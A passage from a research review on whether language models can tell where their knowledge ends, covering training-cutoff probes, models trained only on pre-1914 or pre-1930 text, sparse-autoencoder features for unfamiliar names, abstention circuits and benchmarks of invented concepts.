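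With the dates removed, a probe could still use topic and style. If a model's data end in February 2020, a probe can do well by sorting headlines about Covid lockdowns into the "after" group. Researchers met the same problem in membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. They often used older web pages as examples of training text and newer pages as examples of unseen text. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that a classifier can then succeed without access to the model, by judging whether a text dates from before or after 2023. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024), existing methods largely fail when the test data lack such differences. *FiMMIA* (2025) still found severe differences of this kind in most of the newer text and image benchmarks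 it checked.

Models' activations also mix style with date. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations for four historical eras lie along a smooth curve. When they pushed the activations towards Early Modern English, the model began to write "thou" and "hath". To separate style from time, they collected texts with the same meaning in the styles of different periods, found the main directions in which the texts' activations differed, and subtracted these from the direction for time. The eras they studied are centuries long. Style differs much less between one year's news and the next, but a probe with thousands of examples might still pick up the difference.

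Unfamiliar names are harder to remove, because new events involve new people. Models have internal features that respond to whether a name is known, and a probe could use these to sort headlines. It would then classify Brenda Johnston, who may have been born decades before the cutoff, the same way as the prime minister's child.

### Attempts to control for the cues

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests a model trained on classical Chinese texts meant to end in 1840. To control for style, it uses passages from year-by-year histories that historians compiled after 1910. These cover years on both sides of the cutoff, so their style should change little at 1840. For each year, the study divides the model's prediction error by that of a modern model to correct for passages that are hard for any model. The ratio changed gradually, beginning before 1840, because the main court chronicles in the training data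 stop in 1820. The end of the data therefore affects the model's predictions in a way that style doesn't explain. But detecting this effect requires many passages and a comparison with a second model, so the first model could not use it when answering a question.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) studied facts that change, such as who coaches a football club. They trained probes on six models to detect whether the answer to a question had changed since the model's cutoff. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.94–0.98, but most of the changed answers belonged to questions about recent years, so the probes could rely on the year in the question. When the researchers kept only questions about years after the cutoff, the scores fell to 0.83–0.95.

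Elbadry and colleagues then gave identical questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs. Llama 2's data end in September 2022 and Qwen 2.5's in June 2024, so a club's change of coach in 2023 would be new only to Llama 2. In such cases, the probe on the earlier model almost always gave the higher score (with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998, depending on the pair). Because the text was the same, they conclude that the probes must respond to each model's own knowledge.

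This conclusion is too strong, because the probes were different as well. Each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. Two classifiers trained on those two sets of labels could score the same question differently even if they saw only its text, and the researchers report no comparison with such classifiers. Some pairs also involve up to 985 questions, more than the fifth of the dataset that the researchers set aside for testing, so the probes had probably trained on some of the facts.

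A model whose data end in 2022 has no direct evidence that a club changed its coach in 2023, so the probes could at best have found a sign of how likely a change was. Much of that information is already in the question, since clubs change coaches more often than companies change owners, and a question about 2026 leaves more time for a change than one about 2023. The models also made little use of the signal. When Elbadry and colleagues removed a related direction from Llama 2's activations, none of its 300 test answers changed.

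### What would count as a representation of the boundary

A signal for the end of the training data should give the right result even when the other cues are misleading. Most tests so far include too few questions with misleading cues. The table gives some examples.

| Question | Is the event after the data? | Is the name unfamiliar? | Is there a late year in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Barack Obama born? | No | No | No |
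| Where was Brenda Johnston born? | No | Yes | No |
| What did the UN in 2015 aim to achieve by 2030? | No | No | Yes |
| Where was the prime minister's child, born after the cutoff, born? (year given) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where did a famous actor marry, if the wedding was after the cutoff? (no year given) | Yes | No | No |

An unfamiliarity signal would fail on Brenda Johnston, a date signal would fail on the UN's goals, and both would fail on the actor. The actor's wedding is the hardest case because nothing in the question shows that it is recent. A model would have to infer this from knowing a lot about the actor but nothing about a wedding that newspapers would have covered.

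The signal should also change when the training data change. The cleanest test would put the same questions to two versions of one model, trained in the same way up to different dates. A text-only classifier trained on the same labels would show how much of any difference comes from the labels alone. The implied year passes part of this test, since it moved when Ai2 switched OLMo 2 to newer data, but it needs a year in the prompt. Training order might also provide a signal, since *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that it leaves a trace in activations. Such a trace could date only what a model has learned, so the model would still need some way to recognise an event that left no trace.

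Finally, the signal has to meet Comsa and Shanahan's causal standard for introspection, which here means that changing the signal should switch the model between treating an event as covered by its data and saying that the event came too late. Van Adrichem and colleagues controlled verb tense in this way, but they did not test whether the same direction changes a model's answer about whether it could know of an event.

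## What models trained only on old texts show

Researchers can't easily use modern models to test whether an internal signal of missing knowledge affects what a model says. Developers rarely publish exactly what they trained on, and they have usually taught the model phrases such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". A model trained from scratch only on text from before 1914 avoids both problems. It can't have learned where Elizabeth II was born, because she was born in 1926, and it can't have learned about anything else that happened in the past century. If its developers stop after pretraining, nobody has taught it to decline questions either.

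Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 is a poor substitute for training one only on old texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that the wording affects how much later knowledge appears, and that "Assume today is May 1, 2009" works less well than an instruction to use only information from before that date. A model trained only on old texts has "no posterior knowledge to suppress", as *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) says of a set of Polish models whose data end in 1918.

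The larger models of this kind are recent. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, and Talkie-1930 has 13 billion and a cutoff at the end of 1930. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Finance researchers train smaller models with more recent cutoffs to avoid hindsight in their tests.

### Real and invented history

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* examined what pretraining alone produces, using a small model (318 million parameters) of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. The researchers trained it on 1.56 billion tokens of histories, Confucian and Buddhist works, medical texts and poetry, after removing all Latin letters and Arabic numerals. They did not date the texts, as *Lüshi-1840* points out, so the model's knowledge is limited more by language and subject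 than by time.

The researchers wrote three groups of 92 short statements about Chinese history:

- Real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi.
- Fabricated events, such as the emperor Taizong ordering the conquest of the Arab Empire.
- Semi-fabricated events, which add an invented detail to a real one. The poet Su Shi did pass the imperial examination in 1057, but he did not present the court with the art of flying.

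The model's perplexity, which is higher for text it predicts less well, averaged 31.3 on statements about real events, 74.7 on fabricated ones and 132.8 on semi-fabricated ones. The average for fabricated events was 2.39 times the average for real ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The researchers argue that the model learned facts and not just sentences, because each complete real statement appears at most once in the training data. But parts of these statements appear more often. The phrase about Huo Qubing and Longxi occurs 40 times, while the phrases they checked from the fabricated statements never occur. Familiar phrases could explain much of the difference. "The art of flying" would also be unusual in a court history no matter who was said to have presented it.

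The perplexities of real and fabricated events also overlap. Judging from their averages and spreads, a randomly chosen fabricated event would have a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen real one roughly 77% of the time. Perplexity depends on the kind of text as well as its truth. Ordinary Classical Chinese prompts averaged 229, about three times the average for fabricated events, while a question about outer space, phrased in the classical style, scored only 29.5. A perplexity of 75 can therefore serve as a warning only when compared with the scores of true statements of the same kind.

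### Eight models and their hedges

To measure how often the model expressed uncertainty, the researchers generated 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". These appeared in 8.3% of continuations on familiar topics and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, whereas an honest speaker would use them more often on unfamiliar topics.

The researchers attribute this to a convention in the training texts. In Chinese histories, an official answering the emperor often begins with "This foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed, confident answer. The model learned to use the phrase in familiar kinds of dialogue. On unfamiliar topics it had no pattern to follow and made something up. Given a question about the internet, it wrote about manufacturing in the style of a Qing dynasty official, and given one about Bitcoin, it discussed ritual jade.

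The evidence for the reversal is fairly weak, because the percentages come from seven snapshots of a single training run. The lack of any increase on unfamiliar topics is better supported, since the researchers found the same result in seven other models. Four were versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages, and three were Japanese models from the company rinna, trained on Wikipedia and other web text. None had been trained to answer questions.

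| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, fabricated ÷ real | Hedging, familiar topics | Hedging, unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318M | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56B | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110M | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
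| rinna Medium | 336M | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3B | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Six of the eight models separated real from fabricated history, and the separation grew with model size in both the English and the Japanese family. The two smallest Japanese models had higher perplexity on the real events, though the difference was not statistically significant. True statements can be harder to predict than false ones for reasons such as rare names.

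No model hedged significantly more on unfamiliar topics. GPT-2 XL came closest, but its difference of two percentage points could easily be chance. The English models hedged about 4% of the time on both kinds of topic. The Japanese models hardly hedged, which the researchers attribute to the confident style of Wikipedia. They conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model hedges. The results fit that conclusion, but "entirely" is too strong. The Japanese test used ten questions and the English test thirty, so a small effect of the model's own uncertainty could have gone unnoticed. Counting keywords also misses any hedge that isn't on the list.

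The wording of a prompt also matters, because base models often continue a text instead of answering a question. The opening "The population of Mars is approximately" calls for a number, and few documents that begin this way go on to admit ignorance. GPT-2 XL supplied 6.6 billion. The study therefore shows that the internal difference does not turn into hedging by itself, at least in models of up to 1.56 billion parameters, though the difference may still be usable. The researchers argue that saying "I don't know" requires explicit training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they did not train any of the models to do it.

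### What happens at a known cutoff

TypewriterLM is larger and has a dated boundary. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries. To test it, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries and measured how surprising the model found a description of each event with its year. Their measure is

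bits per byte = −ln p(description) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

where p is the probability the model assigns to the whole description. It resembles perplexity, but dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows comparison between models that split text differently.

The untuned model's surprise averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events up to its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. Surprise stayed roughly flat over the same centuries for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, so later events aren't simply harder to describe. TypewriterLM's surprise began to rise shortly before 1913. Talkie-1930 showed a similar slope when its developers tested it on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that surprise increased after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Part of such a rise must come from new vocabulary. Kocur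 found that the largest Polish model's surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words from the period. Modern Polish models did not show this gap.

Luo and colleagues also asked each model whether it knew of an event and, if so, what it was and what year it happened. The strict score requires the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the lenient score requires only the detail.

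| Model | Strict, before cutoff | Strict, after cutoff | Lenient, before cutoff | Lenient, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, untuned | 0.9% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 0.0% | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 0.1% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930, untuned | 2.9% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Talkie-1930, tuned | 34.5% | 0.0% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

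Knowledge of events almost disappears at the 1913 cutoff, but even the best version of TypewriterLM failed the strict test on about 94% of events that its data could have covered. Failure to recall an event is therefore weak evidence that the event happened after 1913. The question also let the models answer "no", but Luo and colleagues scored only correct answers, so a "no" and an invented date both counted as zero. They do not report how often each occurred.

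*Lüshi-1840* tests more cleanly whether the signal follows the data. It compares two models of 294 million parameters, trained in the same way on Chinese texts selected to end in 1840. The second model's data also included 2.7% more text, from court records and books from later reigns. On later-written histories, the two models' prediction errors differed by no more than 2% for every decade up to the 1810s. The first model's error was 7% higher than the second's for the 1820s, where the added records begin, and 10–20% higher from the 1840s on. Both models processed the same passages, so the wording of the passages can't explain the gap.

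Another of the study's tests shows what a model may do at the edge of its data. The prompt listed the Qing dynasty's reign names in order up to Daoguang (1821–1850). The main model (983 million parameters) continued with names from the end of the previous dynasty and then from the early Qing. The prompt ended with a comma, which called for another name, so the model could hardly have stopped there, but it filled the gap with familiar names as readily as other models fill in an unknown birthplace.

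### Asking Talkie what year it is

The tuned version of Talkie, unlike a base model, can hold a conversation, so users can ask it what year it is. The historian Benjamin Breen did so in 100 separate runs and reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that the median answer was around 1860, some 70 years before the model's cutoff. When he asked who was president of the United States, the answers included Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and James Buchanan, who left office in 1861.

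Old books are written as if their year of publication is the present, so a collection spanning more than a century contains many different current years. Fine-tuning may also have shifted the answers toward earlier years. Talkie's developers taught it to converse partly with etiquette and letter-writing manuals, one from 1859, and Breen thinks these gave it a Victorian manner. That would fit van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that dates in fine-tuning data help determine the year a model gives.

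David Duvenaud, one of the developers of a model trained only on pre-1930 data, wrote in a post that it can't yet introspect well enough to work out its cutoff (quoted in Landymore, *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*). The model also has no system prompt to copy a date from.

A related ability is recognising that a question needs information from a later period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can answer as someone from a given year between 1831 and 1930 would, and includes 62 such questions. It groups these with 172 questions on knowledge and inference. On the whole group, the tuned Talkie scored 22.6 out of 100 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. If every question counts equally, Gemini must have scored at least 93 on the 62 alone. Gemini has the advantage of having learned what people discovered later and roughly when, whereas Talkie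 would have to recognise that it lacks information it has never seen. Saying that a writer in 1880 could not answer a question is therefore a different skill from reporting one's own ignorance, and a model's broad knowledge can make it good at the first.

### Later text in old collections

The control works only if the training data contain no later text. A version of Talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the data with a classifier for anachronistic phrases, but wrongly dated documents and modern introductions and footnotes can still get through.

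Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their likely sources. Library catalogues often date a serial by its first year, so later volumes can enter a collection that is supposed to end in 1913. One leak was the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, which probably came from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. The other, found in an earlier version of the model, was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which probably came from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

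Dates inside the text are also unreliable. Kocur's search for late years flagged a genuine 1908 loan document because its repayments ran to 1968. But Kocur also found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions that the catalogue dates had not flagged.

The first attempt at Lüshi-1840 had a more serious problem. A program dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, so it assigned Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname. The resulting collection contained little from after 1644 except scattered material from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Only one of the study's tests of the model trained on this collection revealed the problem. When asked to continue the list of reign names, the model correctly gave the one after Daoguang. Even the repaired collection includes a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an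 editor working in 1924.

These leaks are too small to explain the broad rise in surprise after a cutoff, and correct answers about later events remain rare. The leaks matter more when interpreting a single answer. If an old-text model correctly answers a question about 1936, researchers often can't tell whether it inferred the answer or learned it from a stray footnote.

### Modern habits from instruction data

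Instruction tuning can also expose a model to information from after its cutoff, because developers now often use a modern model to write or judge the examples. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore limits its tuning data to conversations that someone could have written with knowledge from before 2000.

A model trained only on old texts can still pick up modern behaviour in later training. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's responses during training and Claude Opus 4.6 as a partner in practice conversations. They say this inevitably gave Talkie some modern behaviour, and an earlier version came out of training writing in bulleted lists. This seriously complicates the study of ignorance, because modern assistants have learned to admit that they don't know things. A judge of that kind may reward the same habit, so if Talkie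 declines a question, it may have learned to do so from Claude.

Luo and colleagues built the tuning data for TypewriterLM more carefully. Every response uses only words from a passage published before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 responses, and people checked them. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for hundreds of thousands more responses. This method keeps modern phrasing out of the answers, but it also means that almost every question in the data has an answer. Tuning raised the model's strict score on events before the cutoff from 0.9% to 6.2%, so it evidently helped the model retrieve what it had learned. However, nothing in the procedure would teach the model to say when it doesn't know an answer.

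### What prediction alone supplies

Models assign lower probability to invented events than to real ones, and to events after their training data end than to events before. These internal differences appear to come from training the models to predict text, and the second shifts when the data change. In all these studies, the differences are reliable only over many statements or in comparison with a second model, so they are a much weaker signal than a warning attached to each question.

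Learning to predict old texts does not appear to teach a model to say where its knowledge ends. People in old books often say they don't know something, and a model learns where such remarks usually occur. But no book printed in 1900 could have described the limits of a model later trained on it, so the model has no examples of statements about its own limits.

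## How models recognise names and topics they do not know

Names are useful for finding a signal that a model may not know the answer to a particular question, because the model either has stored facts linked to a name or it doesn't. In 2024, researchers found specific parts of a model's activations that differ depending on whether it has such facts.

### Features for known and unknown names

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one usually helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few of them at a time. In symbols,

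x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

where x is the model's activations, each d is a direction, each a is its strength (usually zero) and b is a constant. Researchers call each entry on the list a feature, and many features respond to one recognisable thing.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used existing sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models to look for features that respond to whether a name is known. They collected nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs and asked the model to complete statements about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Each feature then received a score:

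score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

For example, a feature that is active on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.6 for players. To find features that work for any kind of name, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four categories. They found features for known names the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers.

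In Gemma 2 2B, the top feature for unknown names responds to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men", while the top feature for known names responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also active more often on 283 songs released after the cutoff. As with the probes for future events, this result doesn't show whether the features respond to the songs being new or being unfamiliar.

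### From the name to the answer

Ferrando and colleagues also traced how this signal could affect an answer. The recognition features activate at the name's last token, before attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) fetch facts about the name. In Gemma 2 2B, two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, attended much more to known names than to unknown ones.

The researchers tested whether the features cause this difference by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced the later heads' attention to the name, even for famous names, while adding the known-name direction increased it.

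Steering also changed whether the chat version of the model abstained. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction raised abstention to almost 100%. Editing the weights so that no part of the model could write to that direction sharply reduced abstention. Adding the known-name direction had a smaller effect overall, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

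The effect of steering depends on its strength. When the researchers asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model answered Berlin without steering and declined to say with moderate steering. With slightly stronger steering, it described him as a professional soccer player.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had never been trained to decline questions. Steering the chat model with their features still changed how often it abstained. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning connected a signal from pretraining to a new behaviour. If so, abstention training could build on a signal the model already has. But artificially changing a feature can alter a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that feature.

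### Does the model normally use this signal?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the same features in Gemma 2 2B. Strong steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. They then set the feature at the name's last token to a value near the top of its normal range. Abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

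They also swapped the feature's values between matched questions. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on questions about unknown names than on matched questions about known ones. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from an unknown-name question into a known-name question raised abstention by about 3.4 points, or 12% of that gap. Copying the value from a known-name question into an unknown-name question shows how much of the gap disappears without the feature's usual value.

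The table also includes a simpler signal for each model, the difference between its average activations on unknown and known names.

| Signal | Gap produced by adding the signal | Gap lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-name feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-name feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, average difference | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average difference | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature results is clearly different from zero. In Llama, the average difference is nearly enough to produce the usual rate of abstention on unknown names, but removing it changes little, possibly because the model holds the same information elsewhere and later components can make up for the loss.

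The single features therefore seem to be a small part of why these models abstain. The Llama result is better evidence that a chat model can use a recognition signal at its natural strength, but Che and Li measured the signal in the chat model, so the result doesn't show that the signal came from pretraining.

Ferrando and colleagues' weight-editing result still supports their original claim. They blocked the unknown-name direction throughout the model, whereas Che and Li changed the features at one token in one layer. Intervening more widely can have a much larger effect. In a separate test on refusals, Che and Li found that removing a refusal direction in one place reduced refusals by 5 points, while removing it everywhere reduced them by 45.

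### Why a model answers despite the signal

A model can hold information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model's first word, they measured

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

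The scores are logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities. A positive margin means the model favours answering. On one unanswerable question, for example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 and answered. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive on 11% to 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

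The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers, so the researchers could search for the components that matter to it. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this twice, pushing every gate to open in one run and to close in the other. Most gates moved the way they were pushed. The researchers call the components with the remaining gates the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of all components.

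The researchers labelled a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open against the push, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate closed. Commitment-promoting components tended to appear in earlier layers. Even when a model eventually abstained, its margin moved towards answering through the first 80% of the layers and only then dropped. The researchers conclude that the push towards abstention often comes too late and is too weak to reverse the earlier push towards answering.

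Their experiments support this only in part. Strengthening the abstention-promoting components reduced the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models became more cautious without getting better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Removing the commitment-promoting components made models answer more often, switching 31.7% of cases from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The label "commitment-promoting" is therefore misleading, because the gates select these components for helping to separate the two kinds of question.

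The circuit is still useful for predicting whether a model should answer. A small classifier given the contributions of the circuit's components made the correct choice between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. It also cut abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of classifier scored only about 69% when given randomly chosen components from outside the circuit. The models therefore contain information about answerability that their final decisions don't fully use.

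But this information may not be about gaps in the model's knowledge. The three benchmarks contain questions that nobody can answer definitively, passages that lack the answer, and puzzles with a supporting document removed. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the same components respond to a question about Brenda Johnston, which has an answer the model never learned.

### One direction or several?

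Models also decline questions because they are ambiguous or harmful. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared these reasons with ignorance. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in the part that should make the model abstain:

- **Ambiguity:** when the film *Casino Royale* came out, compared with when the 2006 film did.
- **Ignorance:** who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel, compared with *Pride and Prejudice*.
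- **Safety:** a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, compared with one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

For each reason for abstaining, the researchers used 64 pairs of prompts and subtracted the average activations on the answerable prompts from the average on the unanswerable ones. Adding the resulting direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B generally made the model abstain more for that reason, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions had no systematic effect.

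The three directions overlap only slightly. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.19 between ignorance and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and ignorance, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. All three values are well above those for random directions, which stay within about 0.02 of zero.

Even this small overlap affects behaviour. When the researchers asked the model who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, which has no such character, it at first said it didn't recall her. After they subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Weakening a model's safety refusals could therefore also make it more likely to invent facts.

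Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much closer match between the ignorance and safety directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set had a question to decline for lack of knowledge, a request to refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each.

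Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. Son and colleagues report results from the layer where the two directions are most similar, while Itai and colleagues compare the directions with the largest effects, which come from different layers. Son and colleagues also kept only prompts that all six models refused and controls that all six answered, so both of their directions would include anything that accompanies refusal in general. Itai and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the model should abstain, and the model didn't always abstain when it should have.

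Son and colleagues also trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Probes trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge prompts correctly 80–86% of the time, but those trained on knowledge refusals were correct on only 58–63% of the safety prompts. The researchers suggest that both kinds of refusal begin with a shared process that commits the model to refusing, and that later layers then specify the reason.

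The evidence suggests that the directions are partly separate but share a component of uncertain size. Abstention training could strengthen that component and make a model abstain more often without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know.

### Familiar names with missing facts

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact a question asks for. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports primitive circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that let it "know the extent of its own knowledge". According to Itai and colleagues' summary, the model declines by default, and features for known names suppress that default so that it answers. If they suppress it when they shouldn't, the model makes something up. Lindsey and colleagues produced both refusals and made-up answers by intervening on the circuit. But they say their method gave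 satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their examples come from those successes.

Such a mechanism can fail on the question about the famous actor who married after the cutoff. The actor's name activates the known-name features, which suppress the default, and the model then has to name a wedding venue it never learned. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found have the same limitation, because two correct facts were enough to classify a name as known, and a model that knows an actor's films and birthday may know nothing about the wedding.

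A better signal would depend on both the name and the fact requested. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole question. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, one feature predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.73, which means it would misrank about a quarter of the pairs of right and wrong answers. The feature also responds to text about undisclosed information, such as a report that a fire's cause is still under investigation, so it seems to represent something like "unknown".

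A model can also have a fact but fail to recognise the name in the question. Che and Li asked 500 questions in two versions, one with a common name such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and one with a rare alias such as "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying all the activations at the common name's last token into the alias question recovered almost all of this gain. Copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it, which suggests that the feature accompanies successful recall but isn't enough to cause it.

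How a model responds to an unknown name depends on the kind of fact requested. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about invented people and things, using 15 kinds of relation, such as which instrument a musician played. Models were more likely to invent an answer when the relation was linear, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. Roughly, a relation is linear if one fixed linear transformation turns the representation of any subject into that of its answer. Such a transformation can also produce an answer for an unknown subject, which may be why models are less likely to decline to answer. The researchers call this suggestive and don't claim to have shown the cause.

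### Invented and rare concepts

Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how models respond to unfamiliar concepts on a much larger scale in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They made 62,411 plausible names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they joined parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" and replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with the result to get "entermolecule chemistry". They made "Battle for Wagner" from the names of historical events. They then searched a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens and discarded any name that appeared in it.

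Some questions asked whether the concept existed, while others asked about its meaning, date or place as if it did. The table shows how often some of the 21 models failed to abstain on a sample of about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
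| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

GPT-OSS-20B almost never said that an invented term existed when asked directly, but it often gave a place of origin when asked where one came from. A recognition signal tied only to the name would not explain this difference, because the name is the same in both questions. The model may detect that the name is unfamiliar but still answer when the question implies that the concept is real. It may also tend to say "no" when asked whether something exists.

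The results for meaning probably overstate the problem, since the words in an invented term often suggest a meaning. A model could reasonably explain the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" as a skin inflammation linked to the drug levamisole, but the benchmark counts any answer other than an abstention as a hallucination.

Larger models weren't always better. Llama 3 70B explained invented terms 51% of the time, compared with 26% for the 8B model, and Qwen 3 32B did worse than Qwen 3 14B on all four kinds of question. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common ones, so part of their success came from general caution. In a manual check of 64 abstentions, 17% included a false claim about a related concept.

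Jung and Gonen then compared invented concepts with real ones that appear at most 15 times in the same text collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention rates on invented and rare concepts correlated at 0.76. The correlation was only 0.32 between invented concepts and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. Models therefore seem to respond to a real but rare concept much as they do to one that doesn't exist. An honest answer about Brenda Johnston would be that the model has no information about her, because the lack of a stored fact can't show that there is no such person.

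### Recalling everything and stopping

The tests so far have concerned one name or fact at a time, but to know the extent of a topic, a model must also recognise when it has nothing more to recall. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with fictitious diaries. They trained models on the diaries of between 1,000 and 64,000 invented people, each with one to eight entries, and made every entry a separate document.

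If Tom wrote three diary entries, the training data contain documents headed "Tom's Diary Entry 1", "Tom's Diary Entry 2" and "Tom's Diary Entry 3", each with up to eight details such as "Time: Morning". The researchers then ask the model to recall all of Tom's entries in order. It must reproduce all three exactly and stop without inventing a fourth.

For 90% of the diarists, the training data also included this question and its full answer, so that the models could learn the task. The researchers used the other 10% to select and test models. The models had processed every entry by these diarists, but no document showed the entries together or stated how many there were.

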